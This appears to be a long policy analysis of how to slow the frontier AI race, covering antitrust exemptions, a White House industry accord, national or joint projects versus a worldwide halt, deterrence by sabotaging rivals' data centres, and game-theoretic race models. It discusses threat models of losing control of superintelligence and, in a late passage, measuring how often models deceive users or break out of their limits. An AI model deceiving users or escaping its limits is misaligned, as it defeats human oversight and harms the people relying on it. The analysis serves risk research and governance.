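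Changes to antitrust law could make it easier for developers to agree to pause. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 applies the rule of reason to joint research, and lets companies that notify the government avoid triple damages. Felstead suggests extending it to pauses that have a time limit, a specific safety trigger and outside review. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyberattacks. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for the risks of frontier models, but it covers sharing information and providing assistance, and might not cover an agreement to stop.

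The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could act without Congress. In December 2024 they withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and Lawfare suggests that they could issue new ones promising to judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. However, customers or competitors could still sue, and a later administration could reverse the policy.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Whatever the companies' motives, an exemption would let them make an agreement but wouldn't stop any of them from breaking it. Gan notes that a company would still improve its chance of winning by secretly speeding up. A legal requirement needs no exemption and would also bind companies that didn't want to join.

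### The White House Accord

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the one-page agreement "morally binding".

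Under the agreement, each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor then tests the controls, and an independent board committee oversees the whole system. The companies will meet regularly to set standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement specifies no common auditor or testing method, which seems to let a company choose a lenient one.

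The signatories of the White House's AI Accord believe that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). Leaving safety to each company is almost the opposite of setting a common rule. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

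The audits could still be useful. A company loses less by paying for them if its competitors pay too, and governments would need something similar to check that companies were keeping to a limit on pace. The text also says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Gan points out that such a law would make the audits binding but let each company choose its own speed.

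## The case that a national project provokes rivals and that a halt should come first

Mergers and regulation in the United States would both leave China free to respond. Several writers fear that China would answer a national project with sabotage or war, or by joining a race it has so far stayed out of. Some of them want the two countries to stop developing more advanced AI first and consider a joint project later.

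### The Manhattan Trap

People who want the United States to race usually believe that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. They also assume that governments know this and care most about their own survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept these assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that racing would be extremely dangerous for the state that did it.

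A US national project could provoke China before it succeeds. To gain a decisive advantage, the United States would need to remove China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A Chinese government that understood this would see the project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres or chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, hoping that the United States wouldn't answer a limited attack with nuclear weapons. If the project's security were poor, China could also keep up by stealing the model weights and copying the project's work, so good security would give it more reason to use force.

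Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to race without a serious risk of war:

- China might not realise how powerful superintelligence would be. But then China isn't racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
- The United States might hide its progress. This would be difficult, because a rival can watch the project's energy use, buildings, suppliers and researchers.
- China might think it had a good enough chance of winning to make an attack unnecessary. The race would then be so close that the United States could spare no time for safety.

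The last case is awkward for Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to have a lead long enough to give it time for safety work. A lead that long might also make China attack. Katzke and Futerman go a little too far in saying that no time would be left for safety, since China might believe it could still close a five-month gap. But the project would have to keep its lead within a narrow range, and the limits of that range would depend on what Chinese leaders believed.

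Even without a war, the United States could lose control of the system. A superintelligence able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its owner. Other states could keep up with gradual progress, so a decisive advantage requires very fast progress, which leaves little time to develop methods of control and makes losing control more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. Tests for dangerous behaviour also lose much of their value if nobody can stop when a model fails them.

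Even if a national project kept control of its AI system, it would concentrate power at home. The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over other Americans that the country had over China, making a coup far easier. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race meant to protect democracy could end democracy in the winning country.

Their argument applies only to a race for superintelligence, and they don't object to the United States keeping a general lead in technology. They also address it to people who expect the winner to gain a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner would, partly because rivals could steal the weights. That doubt weakens the case for racing, but it also gives China less reason to attack. A government might instead want a merger to stop American companies from racing each other, but it would then have to convince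 China that this was the real purpose.

### Two ways to describe the race

Supporters of a national project could accept these dangers and still think the race unavoidable, because they could believe that each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate it with the following payoffs, applied here to the two countries. The first number in each cell is the value to the United States and the second is the value to China.

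| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they both held back.

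Katzke and Futerman think that the risks of war, loss of control and concentration of power make winning a race to AGI much less attractive. They call the resulting situation a trust dilemma.

| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here the United States should race only if it expects China to. Let *p* be the probability that China holds back. Holding back is worth an expected 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9. The two countries would therefore need some way to check on each other, but that check could be far from perfect.

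The exact threshold means little, because the payoffs are only illustrations. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also arrive at a trust dilemma, but their payoffs put the threshold at 1/3. They start with the prisoner's dilemma and change three payoffs. They lower the value of a race between the two countries from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not gain decisive power. A country then does equally well by racing alone or by holding back with its rival. Holding back together becomes the better outcome only when they raise its value from 3 to 5 for the benefits of cooperation.

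The disagreement is therefore about whether leaders would rather their own side alone built superintelligence or nobody did. A president who trusted his own side to control it, and cared most about winning, would still see a prisoner's dilemma. Better inspections would not change his mind, because he would want to race even if he knew China had stopped.

Trust matters more to a government that fears the technology. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent would reverse the decision.

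### Deterrence by sabotage

Fear of sabotage might hold countries back even if they didn't trust each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a situation analogous to nuclear mutual assured destruction, in which any state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance would expect rivals to disable its project. They might secretly sabotage its training runs, attack its computers or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centres.

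Hendrycks and colleagues object to a Manhattan-style project because rivals would not wait for it to finish. Other states would have a reason to stop the work whether the project lost control of its AI, which would endanger every state, or kept control, which would threaten the survival of every rival. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of such intervention already exists and want governments to make it more stable. Their proposals include agreed steps of escalation, data centres far from cities, and more openness about what happens inside them.

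Critics doubt that states would carry out the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that Bertrand Russell once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, although the Soviet Union had few or no nuclear weapons when Russell wrote and China had none before 1964. Today the United States and China can both retaliate.

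Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either country starting a war over an activity that looks harmless. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, but they might change their minds if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and Taiwan, with its chip factories, is already a source of tension.

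A project could also use its own AI systems to find and repair weaknesses until cyberattacks no longer worked. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that few cyberattacks have done severe damage, even in wars between states that are good at them. But if covert sabotage failed, a worried rival could only attack with missiles, and it might fire at the wrong data centre if the project had begun to hide its work. Better security would therefore protect the project from spies but make an open attack more likely.

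Barnett and Scher write that mutual threats of sabotage require a narrow range of security. Defences must be strong enough to keep AI from terrorists, but weak enough for rival governments to see what a project is doing and sabotage it. The national project that Harris and Harris want would try to keep those governments out too. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high both under mutual threats of sabotage and under a US national project.

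Deterrence would probably only slow AI down. As chips and methods improved, developers would need fewer large data centres, so rivals would have fewer obvious targets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided about whether governments should rely on deterrence. A worldwide laboratory that included China would remove much of China's reason for sabotage. MacAskill's alliance would begin without China, so it might face the same threat of sabotage as an American project.

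### Is China racing to superintelligence?

If China isn't racing, an American project meant to win a race could start one. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They see none of the secrecy and control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements and actions don't clearly suggest that it is trying to get there first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studied the idea of such a race and found it "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain if the government fears falling behind.

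In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed to low government spending on frontier models, the movement of researchers between countries, and the many models whose weights anyone could download as evidence against a race. A state that expected AI to give it decisive military power would have good reason to stop its companies from giving the weights away. The United States has not always behaved like a country in a race either. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened its export controls and allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

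This evidence is thinner than the number of papers suggests, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum helped write both papers and both rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh. Public behaviour is weak evidence about a secret programme, and low government spending is a poor guide when private companies pay for the research. Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. The evidence is still a good reason to doubt that China had a crash programme that only an American one could answer. It doesn't show what China would do once the United States announced a crash programme, and Forethought's researchers think China would probably speed up.

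### Stopping first

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, calls for a worldwide halt led by the United States and China. Scher and his three co-authors reject a joint project as the first step because nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe. A joint project would have more time than a company in a race, but it would start out knowing no more about how to do this.

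The draft would ban training runs above MAGIC's limit of 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Anyone with chips more powerful in total than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Since better methods could make a small training run dangerous, governments would also ban research that led towards superintelligence or made the treaty harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI. Countries that refused to join might face sanctions and lose access to chips, and members would disrupt those countries' AI projects if necessary.

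The halt would have to be worldwide. Scher and his co-authors estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, someone else might catch up in a couple of years.

They acknowledge that under a halt the world would give up useful AI, the United States would surrender its lead, inspectors might learn military or commercial secrets, and investors would lose money. Some of the new powers could help authoritarian governments, although the draft describes this risk as smaller than on the present course. The halt might last for decades, and no government is ready to begin one. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of loss of control, misuse and war under a halt as low, and the risk of a lasting bad regime as medium. They admit that a halt is "not a complete strategy", because somebody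 must eventually decide how to continue.

### When a joint project could begin

The draft makes a joint project one of the conditions for ending the halt. According to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, it requires a globally monitored project that "proceeds with due caution", an established consensus that methods of aligning superintelligence work, and strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology. The project would therefore begin with safety methods that experts already accepted, whereas MAGIC would have to discover them.

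Finke judges how well the creation of such a project would work as a signal that states could relax their limits.

| Test | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does it show that the danger has been dealt with? | Medium | The project makes room for safety work, but its existence doesn't prove that the work has succeeded |
| Can everyone see that states have met the condition? | High | The existence of a global project would be obvious |
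| Do states keep their freedom to decide? | Low | The project could become powerful compared with any one member |
| Has anything similar worked before? | Low | It might need more cooperation than states have ever achieved |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement. Finke considers the accuracy of the signal most important, followed by the freedom of states, so the project rates high only on a less important test. A state could also abuse the condition. If the treaty required China's membership, for example, China could keep American companies from resuming work by refusing to join.

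None of the arms control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed sets out how members would know that the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end. Finke therefore recommends a five-year halt, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. If members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. A member could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is roughly the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built. These terms would make the treaty easier to sign, but members might return to racing after five years without having agreed on what was safe.

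### Why a project's supporters might not wait

Supporters of a joint project can reply that a halt faces the same enforcement problem. MAGIC and MIRI's draft both require governments to find the world's AI chips, limit large training runs and deal with holdouts. If states could enforce a halt on everyone, they could probably also enforce one that exempts a single laboratory.

A halt also gives its members less reason to stay than a project does. Both MAGIC and MacAskill's alliance would share their gains with countries that gave up training frontier models. MIRI's draft offers safety from superintelligence and possibly other benefits, such as security and access to computing power for permitted uses. This might satisfy a government that sees a trust dilemma, but one that sees a prisoner's dilemma would want more. In the earlier table, a country gets 3 if it and its rival both hold back, and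 4 if it races alone. A project that shared its products could remove the temptation to race by raising the payoff for holding back from 3 to 5. Sanctions that cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2 would also remove it, and a halt can use sanctions as easily as a project can.

The reply is stronger on benefits than on enforcement. Under a halt, any very large training run would break the rules. A joint project would do such runs legally, and its members might use them to hide work of their own. A country that left the project could also take trained researchers with it, and perhaps the weights of a more advanced model than any that existed before the project, whereas a country that left a halt would have to start from older models.

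Neither arrangement is likely to last forever. Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They also think an international monopoly would face some of the obstacles that defeated plans to control atomic energy. They see more promise in joint safety research, which could succeed even if states agreed on nothing else, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

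## Does having fewer competitors make developers more careful?

The case for a single project rests on the premises that competition makes developers invest too little in safety and that merging the developers removes the competition. Nobody has merged several frontier developers, so most of the evidence comes from mathematical models. A researcher specifies what each developer wants and knows, then calculates how careful each would be. Researchers can use these models to determine what a merger would achieve under given assumptions and whether something less drastic would achieve as much, but not how dangerous AI is.

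### A race in which caution costs points

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that later researchers often start from. In it, several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and the chance of disaster is one minus its safety level. For instance, a team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.7 scores 0.2, and if it wins, the chance of disaster is 30 per cent.

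Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, the team's dislike of seeing a rival win. When *e* is 0, teams don't care who builds the AI, and when *e* is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues work out how careful the winner will be under three conditions: teams know nobody's capability, each team knows only its own, or everybody knows everybody's. The last case is the easiest to follow. Call the gap between the two most capable teams the lead. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − lead. Winning is then worth slightly less than *s* − lead to the second team, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets *s* × (1 − *e*). So it has no reason to overtake as long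 as

*s* × (1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − lead, which simplifies to *s* ≤ lead ÷ *e*.

The leader can therefore set its safety level no higher than its lead divided by *e*, and never above 1. Armstrong and colleagues assume it chooses this maximum.

### What a domestic merger would buy

Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead of the second team and 0.5 ahead of the third. If the first two merge and the merged team is no more capable than the leader was, its lead grows from 0.2 to 0.5.

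| | Lead | Safety if *e* is 0.5 | Chance of disaster | Safety if *e* is 1 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the merger | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 | 80% |
| After the merger | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 0.5 | 50% |

The merger helps a lot in both cases, but only because the third team is so far behind. How much a domestic merger improves safety depends on how far the best team outside it trails the leader. If a Chinese developer were 0.25 behind the leader, merging every American company would raise safety only from 0.4 to 0.5 (at an *e* of 0.5), however many companies joined. A merger between the teams in third and fourth place would not improve safety, and would reduce it if the merged team became strong enough to threaten the leader.

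Hostility between teams matters as much as the distance between them. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams into joint projects. But a national project might increase the enmity between countries, as Katzke and Futerman fear. If *e* rose from 0.5 to 1 in the example with the Chinese developer, the merged project's safety would be 0.25, compared with 0.4 before the merger, and the chance of disaster would rise from 60 to 75 per cent.

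### How many teams, and what they know

The formulas for all three conditions can also be used to compare races with five teams and races with two. These figures assume a maximum capability of 1 and an *e* of 0.5.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster with five teams | With two teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 60% | 0% |
| Only their own | 72% | 56% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 42% |

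Armstrong and colleagues think that real teams come close to not knowing their own capability, because developers know what staff and equipment they have but not how hard the remaining problems are. In their model, this ignorance is the safest condition, because teams that know they are close to each other cut their precautions to get ahead.

Fewer teams are safer in every row, but more teams are safer in one case, where the maximum capability is 5, so that skill matters much more than taking risks, and teams know only their own capability. The chance of disaster is then about 1.3 per cent with five teams and 3 per cent with two. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. This is a poor argument against merging, because the danger is small either way and a real merger would keep the strongest developer's staff.

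A bigger weakness of the model as a guide to monopolies is its assumption that the only drawback of safety is falling behind rivals. A team without rivals would therefore choose complete safety in the model. A real monopoly would still be under pressure to move quickly from waiting customers, the need to pay salaries and perhaps a president who wants fast results.

### Separating the prize from the shared danger

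In Gan's model, even a monopoly would rather finish sooner. The model covers a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to spend making its models more capable. Going slower gives safety researchers more time to learn, but it also exposes people to existing systems for longer. In the main calculations, the benefit of the extra learning outweighs the harm of the extra exposure.

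Racing developers go faster than they would together for two reasons:

- They are competing for a commercial prize, and arriving early improves a developer's odds. A one-year head start multiplies its odds against a given rival by 2.5.
- They share the danger. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the future profits of all of them, but each developer counts only its own loss. With three developers, each ignores two thirds of the danger that its speed adds.

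Gan combines these into a hurdle, the amount by which one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a developer will accept it. (The danger is a hazard that adds up over time. A total hazard of 0.12, for example, means an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe.) For *N* racing developers, the hurdle is

*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*.

Here *r* is how much developers discount the future each month, *κ* is how strongly a month's head start affects the odds, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three developers, the first part comes to 0.75 per cent a month and the second to 7.5, so a developer accepts a month's delay only if it cuts the total hazard by at least about 0.083. A common rule slows everyone equally, so nobody's odds change, and whoever sets it counts the whole danger. The required cut is then *r*, or 0.0025, which is one thirty-third as large.

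| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing, with speed half as decisive | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
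| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The row for three racing developers reflects Gan's assumptions. He took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose researchers offered them as judgements, and assumed that racing developers would use half their computing power on capability. He then set *κ* so that the model would produce this race, and calculated the other rows from that starting point. Those rows show how much difference a rule would make if the scenario were right. Someone who rejects the scenario learns little from them about the real risk.

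The benefit is much smaller if the race is assumed to be less dangerous. If the race carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, a common rule cuts it to 3.8 per cent, a fall of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the assumed chance is below about 12 per cent, no value of *κ* can reproduce it. In surveys Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates are 5 to 10 per cent, though they weren't asked to assume such rapid progress. The result also depends on researchers learning more about safety over time. If they didn't, developers wouldn't slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

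The share of the problem that comes from the contest for the prize depends on which of two causes is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the improvement that a common rule brings. Making each developer count all the danger it causes first lowers the chance only to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then brings the remaining 39 per cent of the improvement. Because the two causes multiply each other, Gan also reports the average of the two shares, 65 per cent. At the lower starting risk of 25 per cent, the average is 44 per cent.

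In the model, then, developers that agreed to split the prize equally, whoever finished first, would get most of the benefit of merging without doing so. Making speed half as decisive would also help slightly more than reducing three developers to two. Speed might become less decisive without any agreement if customers could easily switch to a better AI system that came out later.

### Merger or common rule

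With one developer, the prize term in the formula for the hurdle disappears and the rest falls to *r*, the same as under a common rule. Merging all three developers would therefore give the same 69 months and 6 per cent. Merging two of the three would achieve less than a third of that improvement, and merging five into four would achieve none, because four developers would still race as fast as the model allows.

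So the model gives no reason to prefer a merger to a rule that everybody obeys. In practice, they differ in how hard they are to maintain. Under a rule, developers remain rivals and have a reason to cheat. A merger leaves no domestic competitor that could cheat, but the government has to create the project and run it well. Someone who thinks inspectors could catch cheats should prefer the rule, since it leaves several independent companies.

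Gan finds that developers would also slow down as much as under a common rule if they all published their discoveries about capability immediately, because nobody could get ahead. In practice, developers would publish late and leave some research out. Publishing would also help foreign rivals, which the model doesn't include.

That omission also affects the comparison between merger and rule. Company C, nine months behind the leader, would finish after 27 months if it went through the dangerous period at racing speed. A merged project that took 69 months would finish three and a half years later, and even one that accepted only a year's delay would finish three months after C. The 6 per cent is achievable only if no capable holdout is racing. How much of this table a national project could use depends on how far behind the real holdouts are, which is a separate question.

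Restraint could spread more easily among fewer developers. When one developer slows down slightly in Gan's model, its rivals may slow down too, or they may speed up. With *N* developers, rivals slow down if the prize is more than *N* × (*N* − 2) times the value that each developer would have without it. With two developers, any prize is enough. With three, the prize must be more than three times that value, and with five, more than fifteen times. Going from five developers to two might therefore make voluntary restraint work where it previously failed, without creating a monopoly.

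### More money or a careful newcomer

In Gan's model, a merger doesn't change how much computing power each remaining developer has. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources among the firms, each of which splits its share between speed and safety. It reaches a similar conclusion. When there are more firms, together they put more of the pool into speed, which makes a catastrophe more likely if AGI is achieved.

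They also find a critical number of firms, below which the firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. With more firms than that, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do more harm than good, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt them just as much. Dziuda explains in an account of the research from the University of Chicago's public policy school that "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (UChicago Harris, 2026).

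The effect of extra resources on safety changes at the same point. More money for each firm always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it can also make AGI safer because they can afford more safety work, but with many firms it makes AGI more dangerous. This is a reason for caution about the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's plan to give public contracts to several AI companies. The same money might be much less dangerous if it went to one or two developers.

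One result suggests that governments should not always reduce the number of developers. According to UChicago Harris, a government project that put safety before speed could improve the outcome even if private companies continued, because they would respond by becoming more cautious. A public laboratory modelled on CERN could therefore help by joining the race, if it was careful and its rivals believed it would stay careful. The European plans to catch up commercially don't obviously meet that condition. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say that both consolidation and a cautious public project can help in "some environments", so neither is a general remedy.

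### Would two rivals slow down without merging?

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment and see what the other has done. Safety research advances steadily in the background. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of the research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits, and the risk grows with the gap. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

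The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, at least one firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did, so they can't both keep racing. In between, either racing or pacing can persist. In one example, the firms race if the danger is below 0.5 on the model's scale. Above 0.5 they can pace themselves, but racing can also persist at levels up to 1. At 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing themselves, yet neither gains by slowing down if it expects the other to race.

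In that middle range, a merger would solve the problem, but so might a public agreement or an outside auditor that convinced each firm the other would slow down. Faster safety research also makes pacing easier to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, where a merger is much less likely than between two American companies. They don't examine three or more firms, which is a serious limitation for an industry with at least four.

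Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that can hide its internal models for several months can build up a lead before its rival notices and responds. When the danger is moderate, pacing works only if the rival finds out quickly enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in placing evaluators inside the companies, which Anthropic and OpenAI have now promised to allow.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information about rivals makes a race more dangerous, but teams choose a safety level once and can't respond to each other afterwards. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can respond to a rival that speeds up by racing too, and fear of that response keeps both firms slow. Real developers make many decisions over several years, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model. Learning that a rival is close might do more harm near the end of a race, when little time is left to respond.

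### When more danger doesn't slow anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about two states racing to AGI. A catastrophe would hurt both equally, whichever caused it. Suppose that AGI is worth 100 to the first state to deploy it and nothing to the other, and that deployment costs 10 and has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe.

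| Cost of a catastrophe to each state | Expected result of deploying first | Expected result if the rival deploys first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −10 | −50 |
| 1,000 | −460 | −500 |

Deploying first is better by 40 in both rows. The catastrophe makes both choices worse by the same amount, so it doesn't change the difference between them. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the cases in which a state deploys despite expecting a loss, and shows that this region grows as the catastrophe becomes more severe.

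This contradicts Fudenberg and Koh, who find that firms slow down when the danger is great enough. The results differ because the models give players different choices. In Tan's model, a state can deploy AGI now or watch its rival deploy it with the same chance of catastrophe, but it can't prevent deployment altogether. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can reduce the danger by pausing, which may persuade the other firm to slow down too. Tan defends the bleaker assumption by saying that the race has already begun and that each side should expect the other to accelerate. Tan's result no longer holds if that expectation is wrong, and the evidence that China isn't racing to superintelligence suggests it may be.

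A state that trusts its own methods more than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If it put its own chance of success at 60 per cent and its rival's at only 50 per cent, the advantage of going first would be 60 in the top row of the table and 150 in the bottom row. An American project that considered itself more careful than its rival would then race harder the more it feared a catastrophe.

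Tan's players are countries, so merging American companies would not change the number of players. A worldwide project would change the result, because its managers would compare deploying AGI with not deploying it and would wait in both rows of the table. Tan proposes making developers liable for harm and sharing the value of AGI. If the two states in the example agreed to split that value equally, each would prefer to let the other deploy AGI and bear the cost. MAGIC and MacAskill's alliance both offer outsiders a share of the gains, which in this model could stop the race even if the states kept separate projects.

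### What the models leave out

All five models assume that developers know about the danger and want to avoid it. They also treat a merged project as one person with one set of aims, but its teams may compete for chips, promotion and credit, as Hadshar and Davidson point out. In the first model, *e* should be much lower between teams in one project than between companies, but the teams' leads over each other may be tiny. If two teams were 0.05 apart and *e* was only 0.1, the leading team's safety level would be 0.5. A director could order both teams to slow down, which nobody can do to two companies. This rivalry would be a bigger problem in a loose network of laboratories, which MAGIC's designers would allow.

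Governments may have reasons to hurry that don't appear in a model of profit. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's promise that the United States is "leading China, and all others", and will stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues mention that an *e* above 1 would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, but they leave such teams out. Gan's single developer is patient because it discounts the future by only 3 per cent a year. It would take 69 months, longer than a president's four-year term. A president who approved such a delay on the first day in office would suffer the political damage, and a successor might announce the result.

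Competition also encourages some safety work, which a merger might end. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, but finds that they neglect catastrophic risks. This supports the models on catastrophic risks, where the stakes are highest.

Hausenloy and colleagues concede that several independent groups may find better safety methods than a single organisation. In Gan's model, safety knowledge grows at the same rate however many developers there are, so merging them does not slow it. If researchers learned a quarter more slowly, the calculated chance of catastrophe under a common rule would rise from 5.8 to 7.4 per cent, still far below the 75 per cent chance in a race. This assumes, however, that the project has years to make up for slower learning. With a lead of only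 a few months, losing good ideas would do more harm.

Gan finds that racing developers go faster when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels between a quarter and a third of the benefit. This weakens the case for a laboratory that only publishes safety research, though most of the benefit remains.

### What would settle the question

The models make different predictions, and some are testable with records companies already keep. Outside evaluators could note how long a company tested each AI system before release and how close its nearest rival was at the time. If Armstrong and colleagues are right, companies should test for longer when they have a bigger lead. If developers are careless because they don't believe in the danger, the size of the lead should make no difference. The comparison would have to account for the possibility that a company far ahead has a more dangerous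 system, which needs more testing.

A second test is how companies react when a rival pauses, as OpenAI did in September 2026. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would expect the others to become more cautious if they believed the pause would last. Under Gan's main assumptions, only a large slowdown would noticeably slow the others. The share of computing power the other companies used for capability research before and after the pause would be good evidence, but it isn't public. A close competitor dropping out for financial reasons would be even better evidence, since that would resemble a merger without the changes a government might make.

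Researchers also need to measure how much safer a month of delay makes a model. They could spend several more months on one model's safety and compare how often it deceives its users or breaks out of its limits before and after. If the extra months made no measurable difference, neither a merger nor a common rule would accomplish much by slowing development. If they made a large difference, slowing down would be very valuable, and the choice between a merger and a common rule would depend on foreign holdouts and on whom people trusted to run the project.

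No AI developer has had a monopoly long enough to show what it would do with its lead, so the nearest evidence comes from earlier technologies. One case is the atomic bomb, where the question is whether its builders slowed down once they knew that Germany was not close behind.

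## Can a single project stay ahead of those who do not join?

In Gan's model, a careful single developer takes 69 months to get through the most dangerous period of AI development, while a company that starts nine months behind it and races finishes after 27 months. The speed of developers outside a project therefore limits how slowly the project can go and still stay ahead.

### Kinds of holdout

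| Holdout | Main advantage | What could hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Rival great power | Its own chip industry, researchers and spies | Limits on chip exports, or an agreement it likes better than racing |
| Company that moves abroad | Staff who know the latest methods | Chip sellers and cloud companies that refuse to serve it |
| Open-weight developer | Users everywhere who want free models | Its own government |
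| Secret programme | Nobody knows that there is something to stop | Its need for chips, electricity and staff |
| Thief of model weights | No need to train a model | The project's security, and a shortage of chips |

A company that moves abroad can take its researchers within weeks, but it leaves most of its chips behind. According to Finke, the quickest build of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the quickest planned for a one-gigawatt site is 12 months. The company would also need to find someone willing to sell it new chips.

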